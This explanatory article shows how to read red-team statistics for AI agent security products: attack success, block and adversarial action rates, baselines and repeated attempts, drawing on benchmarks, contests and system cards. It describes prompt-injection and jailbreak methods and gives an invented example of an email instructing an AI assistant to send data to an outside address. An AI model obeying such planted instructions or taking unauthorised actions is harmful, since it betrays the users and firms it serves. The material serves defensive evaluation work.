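# How to read red-team results for AI security products: rates, sample sizes and the limits of a single pilot

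## What a red-team campaign against an AI security product is

An AI security product is software that tries to detect or stop attacks on an AI model or an agent built on one. Vendors sell these products to organisations that have put chatbots in front of customers or given AI agents access to email, files and internal systems. One common way to test a product is a red-team campaign, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, by hand or with programs they have written, and someone counts the attacks that succeed. Figures such as "99% of attacks blocked" come from these counts. They are hard to interpret because they depend on what the testers attacked, what methods they used, and who decided whether an attack had worked.

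An agent is a language model connected to ordinary software. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information (a web search, a file read), and execution tools, which change something (sending an email, running a command). An agent with both kinds can read an attacker's words and act on them, while a chatbot with neither can do little worse than produce bad text.

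In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a line in a document can work as a command, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025). NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs what an outsider typed into a form. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, typing to the model. It is indirect when the text comes from a document, web page, email or tool result, and the user is then often the victim. Kim and colleagues similarly separate attackers by access. An external adversary cannot talk to the agent and has to leave text where the agent will find it. They consider this position the most constrained but highly realistic. A buyer should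 look for this distinction early in any report, since a week of testers typing into a chat window is weak evidence of how the product handles planted emails.

### Where the products act

Text enters and leaves an agent at several points, and a product can inspect it at any of them. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four: the user's prompt, the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final answer. An input filter checks the prompt and the returned content, an action checker checks the proposed tool call before it runs, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The Agent Control Specification, an open standard that Microsoft describes on its developer site, defines eight points, including the agent's startup and shutdown. At each point, a policy can allow the step, issue a warning, deny the step or escalate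 it.

Many products combine several of these. Anthropic describes two layers in the "auto mode" of its Claude agent. The first scans incoming tool results, such as file contents and web pages, and adds a warning to what the model reads if something looks like a hijacking attempt. The second evaluates each action before it executes. A gateway runs its checks in the network, between the agent and the things it calls. One gateway project, agentgateway (2026), covers the moments before and after each model call and tool call, and leaves startup, user input, final output and shutdown to other components. A test of the gateway alone therefore measures something different from a test of the gateway with those components. Layers can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues give the example of a sanitiser that strips out safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on.

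Sources use the word "output" differently. Anthropic calls its action check the output layer, and Kim and colleagues also file checks on tool calls under output guardrails, while Microsoft uses "output" for the final reply. It is safer to call a tool call an action and keep "output" for the reply that the user sees. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a proposed defence framework for agents, places its output check at the very end, where it can still block a reply after an attack has influenced the agent. This helps if the attacker wanted something in the reply, but it is too late to stop an email that the agent sent two steps earlier.

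Some products ask a person to decide whether an action should go ahead. OpenAI recommends that agents pause for human approval before they cancel, edit or run something sensitive. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts tire people out until they approve blindly, so counting every approval request as a stopped attack assumes that the person is alert.

### One email, from inbox to verdict

In an invented example, Maria, who works in a small firm, asks her AI agent to summarise the morning's email. One message is from a tester posing as a supplier. The tester asks about a delivery date, then instructs any AI assistant reading the message to send the office lunch rota to an outside address. The tester chose the rota because nobody would mind if it leaked.

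The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the messages. If the firm has an input filter, it acts at this point and may remove the planted sentence, attach a warning or miss the sentence entirely. If the filter misses it, the model reads the sentence along with everything else. The model may ignore it, in which case the attack fails without any help from the product. If the model instead proposes to send the rota, an action checker compares that proposal with Maria's request, finds that she asked only for a summary, with nothing to be sent outside the firm, and denies the call. The assistant then writes the summary, and an output filter correctly passes it because there is nothing wrong with it. Without the action checker, the assistant would have sent the rota, and Maria would have read the same summary.

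The planted text is the payload. The scenario combines Maria's request, the attacker's goal (get the rota) and the place where the payload appears (the body of an email). NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from January 2025, uses almost the same unit. Each of its "hijacking scenarios" pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task, and the testers count the agent as hijacked if it completes the injection task.

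A run is one execution of one scenario with one payload. Models can produce different results from the same input, so an email that fails once may work on another try, and testers often run a scenario several times. The campaign is the whole set of runs that a report summarises. If the testers combine each of eight requests like Maria's with each of five attacker goals, always using the email body, they have 40 scenarios. Running each scenario ten times makes a campaign of 400 runs.

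A red-team campaign takes place in an environment, which is the deployment under test. It includes the model and its version, the tools and permissions, the contents of the mailbox, the assistant's instructions, the product's settings and the ordinary traffic. The environment can be a real firm's or a simulated one. NIST used AgentDojo for its blog, a testing framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking). Maria's firm would be a different environment from these four, and a result from one environment may not hold in another.

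A campaign also needs a judge to decide how each run ended. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. For the lunch rota, a program that searches the outgoing mail is enough. It is much harder to tell whether a summary has been subtly slanted in a supplier's favour, and the judge will make mistakes in such cases.

Even the easy run can be scored differently depending on the rate used. Maria's assistant attempted the attacker's action, but the product stopped it and the attacker got nothing. The run counts towards the adversarial action rate (the share of runs in which the agent attempts an action that serves the attacker) and the block rate (the share of attacks the product stops or flags). It does not count towards the attack success rate (ASR), which counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

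### Finding flaws and estimating rates

People run red-team exercises for two purposes, and a campaign that suits one of them can be nearly useless for the other.

The older purpose is to find flaws. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four failures that the company's red team saw repeatedly over six months of assessing agents: missing access control, tools that let an attacker run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys left in plain text. The team gives no success rate, and none is needed, because an agent that holds one employee's credentials and answers to everyone on the network is a problem however many attempts an attack takes. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, describes a similar approach. The firm's testers give an agent an objective, let it choose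 how to get there, put obstacles in its way and watch. The client receives an account of what a realistic attacker could achieve, which controls failed and how severe each finding is, with the evidence needed to reproduce it.

In a red-team campaign, one successful attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, regardless of sample size. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 red-teamers launched more than 272,000 indirect prompt injections at 13 models. It found that "no model came out clean", so each had at least one vulnerability. A campaign with no successful attacks is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. NIST cautions in its taxonomy that evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and that they measure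 a system at one moment only.

Estimating a rate differs from hunting for flaws because failures count as much as successes, and how the tester selects cases determines what the rate means. A tester who hunts for flaws drops whatever fails and follows up whatever works, which is good practice for finding flaws but distorts the success rate. Suppose she tries 30 wordings of the rota request on Maria's assistant and only the last one works. If she stops there, her success rate is 1 in 30, or about 3%. If she sends another 70 variations on the wording that worked and 50 of them succeed, it is 51 in 100. The assistant, the product and the flaw are the same in both cases, so the rate changes only because of which cases she chose to test. To estimate a rate, she would have to fix the rule for choosing cases beforehand and count every case.

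A fixed list has the opposite drawback, since nobody following it stops to pursue a near miss. The same campaign can still be used both to estimate a rate and to look for flaws. Suppose that in the 400 runs at Maria's firm the product stopped 396 attacks and missed four, a success rate of 99%. Someone looking for flaws would read the four transcripts, and if all four came from the same scenario, she would have found a specific weakness that the percentage doesn't show. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism. They mainly criticize the use of percentages, and above all the conclusions people draw from them.

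### What a figure can claim

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical medical trial to separate three kinds of claim. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new one. The descriptive claim is that a larger share of the trial's patients survived on the new treatment, which nobody can dispute. The inferential claim is that patients in general would survive longer on it. This is an estimate about people outside the trial, so it depends on who was in the trial and how many they were. The evaluative claim is that the new treatment is better. For that to be true, the inference must hold and three-year survival must be the right thing to care about, once side effects, cost and access are considered.

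They write about jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse, and focus on comparing success rates between systems or between attacks. They say that their reasoning applies to other kinds of red-teaming, and it carries over to security products with little difficulty. Even a buyer who reads a single block rate is comparing the product with a rival's or with having no product at all.

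For the campaign at Maria's firm, the descriptive claim is that the product stopped 396 of 400 attacks. An inferential claim would be that it stops about 99% of some wider population of attacks, but that population is hard to specify. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify it through a threat model that states what counts as success, how the attackers' goals are distributed, and under what conditions the attackers work, including their resources and information. The comparison with medicine makes the security test look more reliable than it is, because attackers can write new payloads once they know what the product catches, while patients don't change their illness in response to what they learn about a drug.

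The evaluative claim is that the product is good enough to rely on. Whether it is depends on what the four missed attacks could have done, how many of Maria's legitimate emails the product held up, and whether the testers defined success sensibly. A definition can be exact but worthless, like the one Chouldechova and colleagues imagine, under which a system misbehaves whenever its response contains the word "hibiscus".

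People usually move between these claims without noticing. For example, a vendor might truthfully write, "In a pilot with a professional-services customer, our gateway blocked 99% of prompt-injection attacks." The head of IT at a hospital reads this and tells a colleague that the gateway blocks 99% of prompt-injection attacks. She has left out the pilot and changed "blocked" to "blocks", so her claim now covers attacks that nobody has run, on an agent that handles patient letters instead of lunch rotas. A week later, with no new evidence, she makes an evaluative claim, writing in a memo that the hospital can let its assistant read outside mail with the gateway in place.

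She could gather the missing information. To say "blocks", she would need to know how the testers chose their 40 scenarios and how closely Maria's firm resembles a hospital. To write the memo, she would also need a rough idea of how often attackers will try and how much harm one successful attack would do. Even if the gateway stopped exactly 99% of attacks, it would miss ten out of a thousand planted emails a year. Whether the hospital can tolerate ten misses depends on what its assistant has permission to send.

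## What adversarial action rates, attack success rates and block rates count

Each of these three rates is a fraction, and a percentage alone doesn't show the numerator or denominator. The adversarial action rate is the number of runs with an attempted adversarial action, whether or not it was stopped, divided by all the runs in the campaign. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a benchmark for agents that reach their tools through a shared standard, defines the attack success rate (ASR) simply as successful attack instances divided by total attack instances. The block rate is the number of attacks the product stopped or flagged divided by all the attacks the testers sent.

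"Stopped or flagged" combines two different outcomes, since a detector can flag an email that the agent has already sent. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system that sets traps for hijacked agents, measures them separately. Its attack success rate counts the attacks in which the agent executed the attacker's action, and its detection rate counts the attacks that the system flagged. If a vendor's block rate includes flagged attacks, a buyer should ask how many of them succeeded.

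### Attempts and completed attacks

"Adversarial action rate" has no standard definition. Benchmarks use other names for similar measures, so a vendor who uses the phrase has to define it. The closest published measure is the Unauthorized Action Rate in *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate Android phones. It is the share of attack trials in which the agent takes at least one unauthorized action. The study also reports a Context Drift Rate, for payloads that influence the agent's reasoning or plan, and an attack success rate (ASR), for attacks that reach their objective.

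Other measures have similar names but count different things. The Action Divergence Rate in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) measures how often the agent's first action after an injection differs from what it would have done without one, even if the agent merely got confused. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant false memories in an assistant. Its Adversarial Usage Rate is the share of sessions in which the planted memory affected the assistant's behaviour, out of those in which the assistant retrieved it.

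Many attacks get partway and then fail. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's objective was complete at the end of only 17.1%. Counting engagement with a pop-up is a looser test than counting attempted adversarial actions, so the adversarial action rate and attack success rate in a vendor's report might be closer together. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, sorts runs into four groups: the system refuses at once, starts and then refuses, carries on but fails, or achieves the attacker's goal. A system that starts and then refuses may already have done something harmful, so testers have to decide in advance whether such a run counts as an attempt.

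Some published attack success rates actually count attempts. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) counts a success when the agent submits an unauthorized dangerous operation. One test in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) is stricter on the agent. It counts a success as soon as the agent invokes an attacker's tool, even if the agent later retracts, on the grounds that the unsafe decision has already happened. That is fair for testing the agent's judgement but less useful for testing an action checker, which acts after the agent has decided.

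Counting partial successes can raise an attack success rate considerably. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs against one harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. Its rule-based judge classified 5.6% of runs as full successes and another 2.0% as partial compliance. A second judge classified 5.3% as full successes and 7.3% as partial compliance. The full-success rates are close, but including partial compliance raises them to 7.6% and 12.6%.

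An attack can also succeed without any adversarial action. If a planted email makes Maria's assistant slant its summary in a supplier's favour, the attack has succeeded even though the assistant called no tool that it shouldn't have. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the unauthorized change appears in either an action or an output. In a campaign with many such attacks, the ASR could be higher than the adversarial action rate.

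### Which cases stay in the denominator

Testers sometimes remove runs before they calculate a rate. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), another benchmark for phone agents, drops every run in which the agent was too weak to reach the payload. This is sensible, because an agent that can't open an email hasn't resisted the instructions inside it, but it changes the rate. Suppose Maria's assistant fails to open the mailbox in 100 of 400 runs, and the attacker gets the rota in 12 of the others. The ASR over all 400 runs is 3%, which is the better measure of how often the whole attack works. Over the 300 runs in which the payload arrived, it is 4%, which is the better measure of how the assistant handles a planted email.

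*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports its attack success rate both over all cases and over only the cases in which the agent completed the user's task. The second rate is useful because a user whose task was completed has little reason to suspect an attack.

Each stage of an attack usually has its own denominator, so the rate for one stage can overstate how often the whole attack works. *Hidden in Memory* measures how often the assistant stores a planted memory, how often it retrieves a stored one, and how often a retrieved one changes its behaviour. If each rate were 50%, the whole attack would work 12.5% of the time, but someone who quoted only the last stage would report 50%.

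The denominator can also be the number of agents tested. Gray Swan reports that participants in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, about 3.4% of attempts. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes what appears to be the same contest and reports a "100% success rate on all the agents". Both figures can be right, because one success in tens of thousands of attempts is enough to count an agent as broken.

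### One campaign with four headlines

In an invented campaign, testers send 1,000 payloads to an agent with no security product, and 80 succeed. They then install a product with an input filter and an action checker, and send the same payloads again. The filter flags and removes 900. The agent reads the other 100 and attempts an adversarial action in 40 cases. The action checker stops 10 of these, and the other 30 succeed. For simplicity, every attempted action in this example succeeds unless the product stops it.

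| Headline | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "90% blocked" | 900 flagged ÷ 1,000 payloads |
| "97% of attacks failed" | 970 failures ÷ 1,000 payloads |
| "62.5% fewer successes" | (80 − 30) ÷ 80 |
| "92% of attacks failed" | 920 failures ÷ 1,000 payloads, with no product |

A vendor could truthfully publish any of the top three figures. It could also raise the block rate to 91% by counting the action checker's 10 stops. The 97% is the most impressive figure but the least informative about the product, because 92% of the attacks fail without the product.

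The input filter and the action checker affect different rates. With no product, the agent attempts an adversarial action in 80 runs, so the adversarial action rate is 8%. The filter lowers this to 4%, because the model never reads the payloads that the filter removes. The action checker can't lower it any further, since it acts only once the agent has made an attempt. What it lowers is the ASR, from the 4% there would have been with the filter alone to 3%:

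ASR = adversarial action rate × (1 − share of attempts stopped) = 4% × (1 − 10/40) = 3%

The formula assumes that the attacker needs the agent to take an action, so it doesn't cover attacks like the slanted summary. But it shows why a vendor who reports only a fall in the adversarial action rate has given no evidence about the action checker. If the product were only an action checker and it stopped every attempt, the adversarial action rate would still be 8%, while the ASR would be zero.

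In the example, the filter flags 90% of the payloads but catches only half of those that work without it. Without the product, 80 payloads lead the agent to attempt the attacker's action, and with the filter on, 40 still do. Of the 900 payloads the filter flagged, 860 would have failed anyway.

### Why testers need a run with the product off

If the vendor reveals only that 30 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded with the product on, readers can't calculate the product's effect, because they also need the success rate with the product off. The absolute reduction is the success rate with the product off minus the rate with it on, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the rate with the product off.

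| Successes with product off | Successes with product on | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 0 points | 0% |
| 80 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 5 points | 62.5% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 27 points | 90% |

In all three cases the vendor can say that 97% of attacks failed, including the case in which the product did nothing.

Knowing the block rate as well doesn't solve the problem. If the filter flags 900 of 1,000 payloads and 80 of the 1,000 are capable of succeeding, those 80 might all be among the 900 it flags, or as many as all 80 might be among the 100 it lets through. A 90% block rate is therefore compatible with any ASR from 0% to 8%, before accounting for the action checker.

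Real filters can also do better than their block rates suggest. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which teams attacked an email assistant protected by detectors. In the first phase, the detectors missed about 180,000 attacks, of which 7,200 (4%) got the assistant to call its email-sending tool. They caught about 183,000, of which 34,000 (19%) did so. The detectors caught about half of all attacks but more than four-fifths of those that got the assistant to call the tool. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal.

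The runs with the product on and off have to use the same payloads. If a weaker team writes the payloads for the run with the product on, the success rate will fall even if the product is useless. Using the same payloads also lets a reader compare results payload by payload. The drop from 80 successes to 30 might mean that the product prevented 50 attacks, or that it prevented 55 and let in five that had previously failed. An attack that failed before can succeed because models vary from run to run, or because the product interferes with the agent's own safeguards. Because of that variation, one pair of runs can't show for certain what the product did to a single payload, but the comparison is more reliable across many payloads.

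The testers should also hold the model version, tools, permissions and scoring fixed. For the "off" run, they should remove only the product and keep the model's training and the platform's built-in protections, because the customer will have those whether or not she buys the product. To measure each layer's effect separately, they would need one run with only the filter on and another with only the action checker on. In the invented campaign, the action checker stopped a quarter of the attempts, but it was tested only on attempts that came from payloads the filter had missed. It might stop a larger or smaller share of the attempts that the blocked payloads would have produced.

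The absolute reduction depends heavily on the model the product protects. In *ANGLER*, pop-up attacks on GPT-4o, an old model, achieved their objective in 42.3% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with pop-ups and similar attacks in at most 5.4%. A product that halved successful pop-up attacks would lower the success rate by about 21 percentage points on GPT-4o and fewer than three on GPT-6.1 Sol, although the relative reduction would be 50% for both. A customer with the newer model shouldn't expect the absolute reduction a vendor measured on the older one. That customer might still need protection from other attacks, since direct prompt injection succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5% of cases.

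### PROACT-Agent's fall from 20.82% to 0.40%

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROACT-Agent*, ran tests with and without their own guard. The guard reads the agent's history each time a tool returns a result, and ends the task if it classifies continuing as unsafe. It works much like an input filter, except that it ends the whole task instead of removing a payload. The researchers, most of whom work at the carmaker Changan, used the four simulated environments of *AgentDojo* (2024), the framework NIST also used.

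Jia and colleagues used a sound baseline: they ran the same 10,439 cases with and without the guard and scored both runs with AgentDojo's own checks. Attacks succeeded in 2,173 cases (20.82%) without the guard and 42 (0.40%) with it, an absolute reduction of 20.42 percentage points and a relative reduction of 98.07%. The effect is large by either measure, although 79% of the attacks failed even without the guard.

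The overall ASR without the guard, 20.82%, depends on the mix of cases. The unguarded ASR was 56.62% in the Slack environment, 40.06% in Travel, 36.87% in Banking and 5.16% in Workspace. The unweighted average of these four rates is 34.7%, well above the overall figure, so Workspace must supply a large share of the cases. If each environment had equal weight, the absolute reduction would be 34 points instead of 20, but the relative reduction would still be about 98%.

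Jia and colleagues also report that the guard blocked 7,432 of 7,501 unsafe cases, or 99.08%. A different model was used to label the point where each case became unsafe. The denominator includes only cases that the guard stopped at exactly that point or never stopped, and leaves out those it stopped too early or too late. The researchers warn that these counts can't be subtracted from those behind the ASR, because the two sets of cases are different populations. Still, 7,432 blocks is more than three times the 2,173 attacks that succeeded with no guard, which suggests that most of the blocks stopped attacks that would have failed anyway.

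The 98% has limits that matter to a buyer. Jia and colleagues protected only one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They left five of the 16 attack types they ran out of the figure, all denial-of-service attacks, which aim to stop the agent from doing its job. The exclusion is reasonable, because a guard that ends the task can itself make such an attack succeed, but it means the 98% doesn't reflect this drawback of the design. The guard also ended 7 of 97 harmless tasks, and it can't undo a tool call that has already finished.

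### Figures from two vendors' press releases

A press release reliably shows what a company claims, but it is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. An assessment of 100 agents, reported in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), found that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification. Even a buyer who accepts every number in a release has to check which counts the company used to calculate each rate.

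Straiker (2026), which sells protection for AI agents, announced in July that its researchers had run "thousands of adversarial scenarios", with more than 1,700 successful exploits. Its percentages for coding and productivity agents count only the attacks that succeeded. Of those on coding agents, 36% let the attacker run commands on the developer's machine (remote code execution). Of those on productivity agents, such as office assistants, 91% ended with data leaving silently.

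The percentages therefore describe how severe successful attacks tend to be and don't measure how often attacks succeed. If 100 of 200 attacks on coding agents succeeded and 36 of those led to remote code execution, that would be 18% of attempts. If 100 of 10,000 succeeded, the same 36 would be 0.36%. Straiker's release doesn't give the number of attempts for either kind of agent. Its overall figures don't help much either, since 1,700 successes would be 85% of 2,000 scenarios but 19% of 9,000, and one scenario might produce several exploits. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, kept the words "of successful attacks" when it covered the release. A reader who drops the word "successful" would wrongly conclude that 91% of attacks steal data.

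Armadin (2026) sells automated attacks that test an organisation's defences. In August it described a three-day exercise against one large institution, in which its AI agents "generated 17 million offensive actions". The exercise tested the institution's ordinary network and web applications, not an AI security product, but the figure could easily appear in a comparison with tests of such products. Armadin also reported 26,000 agents, 1,300 attacks, 238 findings and 38 validated attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses that an intruder could follow.

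The 17 million "offensive actions" are steps within the 1,300 attacks, about 13,000 per attack. According to the release, attacker activity made up one in every 13,338 of the 231 billion events recorded during the exercise, or about 17.3 million events, so an offensive action may be little more than one line in a log. The steps also depend on one another, since an agent that is blocked will choose its next step accordingly. Armadin says that its agents adapted to the defences they met.

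Treating the steps as independent attacks would be misleading. Dividing the 38 attack paths by the 17 million actions would let the institution's suppliers claim that 99.9998% of attacks had failed. Dividing by the 1,300 attacks gives 2.9%, which is more sensible but still isn't an ASR, because the release doesn't say how many attacks contributed to each path. Armadin's partner TENEX.ai, which ran the defence, used alerts as its denominator. It "triaged 100% of 101,169 alerts", a count that excludes any offensive action that didn't raise an alert.

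## How repeated attempts change the success rate

The rates so far count each run once, but an attacker whose first email fails can usually send another. A report can give the success rate per attempt, which is the share of individual runs that succeed. It can also give the share of scenarios in which at least one of the attacker's k attempts at that scenario succeeds. Reports may call either figure the "attack success rate".

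At Maria's firm, the testers ran each of 40 scenarios ten times, and the product missed four of the 400 attacks. If those four succeeded, the success rate per attempt is 1%. That rate alone doesn't show what share of scenarios were broken within ten attempts. The share could be as low as 2.5%, if all four successes came from one scenario, or as high as 10%, if they came from four different ones.

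### The formula and its assumption

People often convert one rate into the other with a short formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

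With p at 1% and ten attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%.

The formula is correct for a single scenario whose p is known. Applying it to a campaign's average assumes that every scenario has the same p. Suppose instead that the attack works half the time in two scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 98. The average is still 1%. After ten attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the two weak ones (the chance that all ten attempts fail is 1 in 1,024 for each) and in none of the rest, so the success rate is about 2%.

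| Attempts per scenario | All 100 scenarios at 1% | Two scenarios at 50%, 98 at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% |

In the uneven case, the extra attempts go to scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can't break. As long as the attempts are independent, unevenness can lower the success rate over repeated attempts but not raise it, so the formula gives an upper limit for any campaign with the same average success rate per attempt.

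Repeated attempts can also fail to be independent. If a filter uses fixed rules and catches an email once, it will catch the same email ten times, so the ten runs amount to one test. Rewording the email slightly may not make the runs much more independent. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated.

### Best of 392 against a single try

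Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks that were given very different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues had proposed one of them, Generation Exploitation, which leaves a harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established jailbreak that uses a 500-step search to find a string of characters to add to the request.

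Huang and colleagues generated one response per request for GCG, using the string from its last step. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. A request with a 1% chance of working on one try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

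They also tested how much the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 responses to each request under every setting. When they counted one response per request, the success rate was about 20% under nearly all settings. When they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with the temperature, the main control on randomness. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of those that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success. A 2% chance per try, for example, gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

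In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unmodified requests from a study of 17 jailbreaks and resampled each one 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were so mild that answering them would break no reasonable policy. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% doesn't indicate how current systems would perform. The result still matters for measurement because repeating unmodified requests scored nearly as high as the best jailbreak.

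A vendor could create the same mismatch by measuring its own product with one attempt per scenario and quoting a rival's result after 50 attempts. Its product would look far better even if the two were identical.

Success rates with the same label aren't always comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that in some papers "Top-1" means the share of requests with at least one success, while in others it means the success rate of the single best attack. Suppose a tester sends five payloads in each of 100 scenarios, and each payload works in ten scenarios, with no overlap between payloads. The best single payload has a success rate of 10%, but at least one payload works in 50% of the scenarios.

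### The Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports an unusually large set of repeated attempts, from a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make agents break stated policies in 44 scenarios. In one, an agent working as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private. Only about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once on every behaviour tested.

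According to Gray Swan, the most resistant model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, which failed in 1.47% of chats, and the least resistant was Llama 3.3 70B, which failed in 6.49%. But participants held 110,089 chats with that Claude model, about 2,500 for each behaviour, and 1,613 of them ended in a break, an average of 37 per behaviour.

The rate per attempt also depends on when people stop. The main leaderboard ranked participants by unique breaks, so someone who had broken a target had a reason to move on to another, and hard targets would have received a disproportionate share of attempts. Suppose 50% of attempts succeed against one target and 1% against another, and an attacker works on each until the first success. On average this takes two attempts at the easy target and 100 at the hard one, or two successes in 102 attempts, a rate of about 2%. If each target had received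 the same number of attempts, the rate would have been about 25%.

Zou and colleagues also report that nearly all agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 queries. They used a different set of attacks for this result, so it can't be derived from the 3.4% with the formula, which gives 30% after ten attempts and 97% after 100. The researchers filtered the contest's successful attacks with a stricter judge, kept up to five for each combination of behaviour and model, and sent the resulting 4,700 attacks to 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. One query from this set succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten queries succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

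The 10-to-100 result therefore applies to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked somewhere. The 3.4% figure comes from contestants who were still looking for such attacks, with immediate feedback and prize money to keep them going. The 10-to-100 result is more relevant to a buyer worried about attacks that circulate among criminals.

### Claude Opus 5 at one attempt and at 15

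Anthropic no longer reports results on that older set of attacks, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, came out in July 2026 and uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 indirect prompt injections. These cover 28 scenarios, and the selection favoured attacks that worked on many models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

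| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's figure for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three models resisted attacks better over 15 attempts than the formula predicts, as expected if some scenarios are much weaker than others. The gap is large for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rounding makes its size uncertain for Opus 5. The gap can grow with more attempts. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% and 99%.

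The number of attempts also changes how the models compare. An attacker with one try is about 15 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 tries is 10 times as likely.

Anthropic was testing its own model against competitors, which is a reason for caution. It tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the other companies' models through public services that may have included some, which would if anything have helped the competitors. A more serious limit is that the attacks came from a fixed list. The figures for Opus 5 are also no longer the newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results on all its prompt-injection tests.

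Many developers' reports don't allow this kind of check. VentureBeat found in early 2026 that Anthropic published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google published nothing comparable. OpenAI has since released average success rates for indirect injections against its GPT-5.6 models: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Luna has the lowest average, but the order is reversed in Anthropic's figures for 15 attempts, with Sol at 20.0%, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The two companies used different attacks, so the number of attempts may not be the cause of the reversal, but a reader who has only the averages can't rule it out.

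### How unevenly the successes fall

The Opus 5 system card also reports how many scenarios were broken in three tests with adaptive attacks, which shows the unevenness. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on and no additional safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the rate per attempt, but it is only a rough guide because adaptive attempts are not independent.

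| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Formula's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

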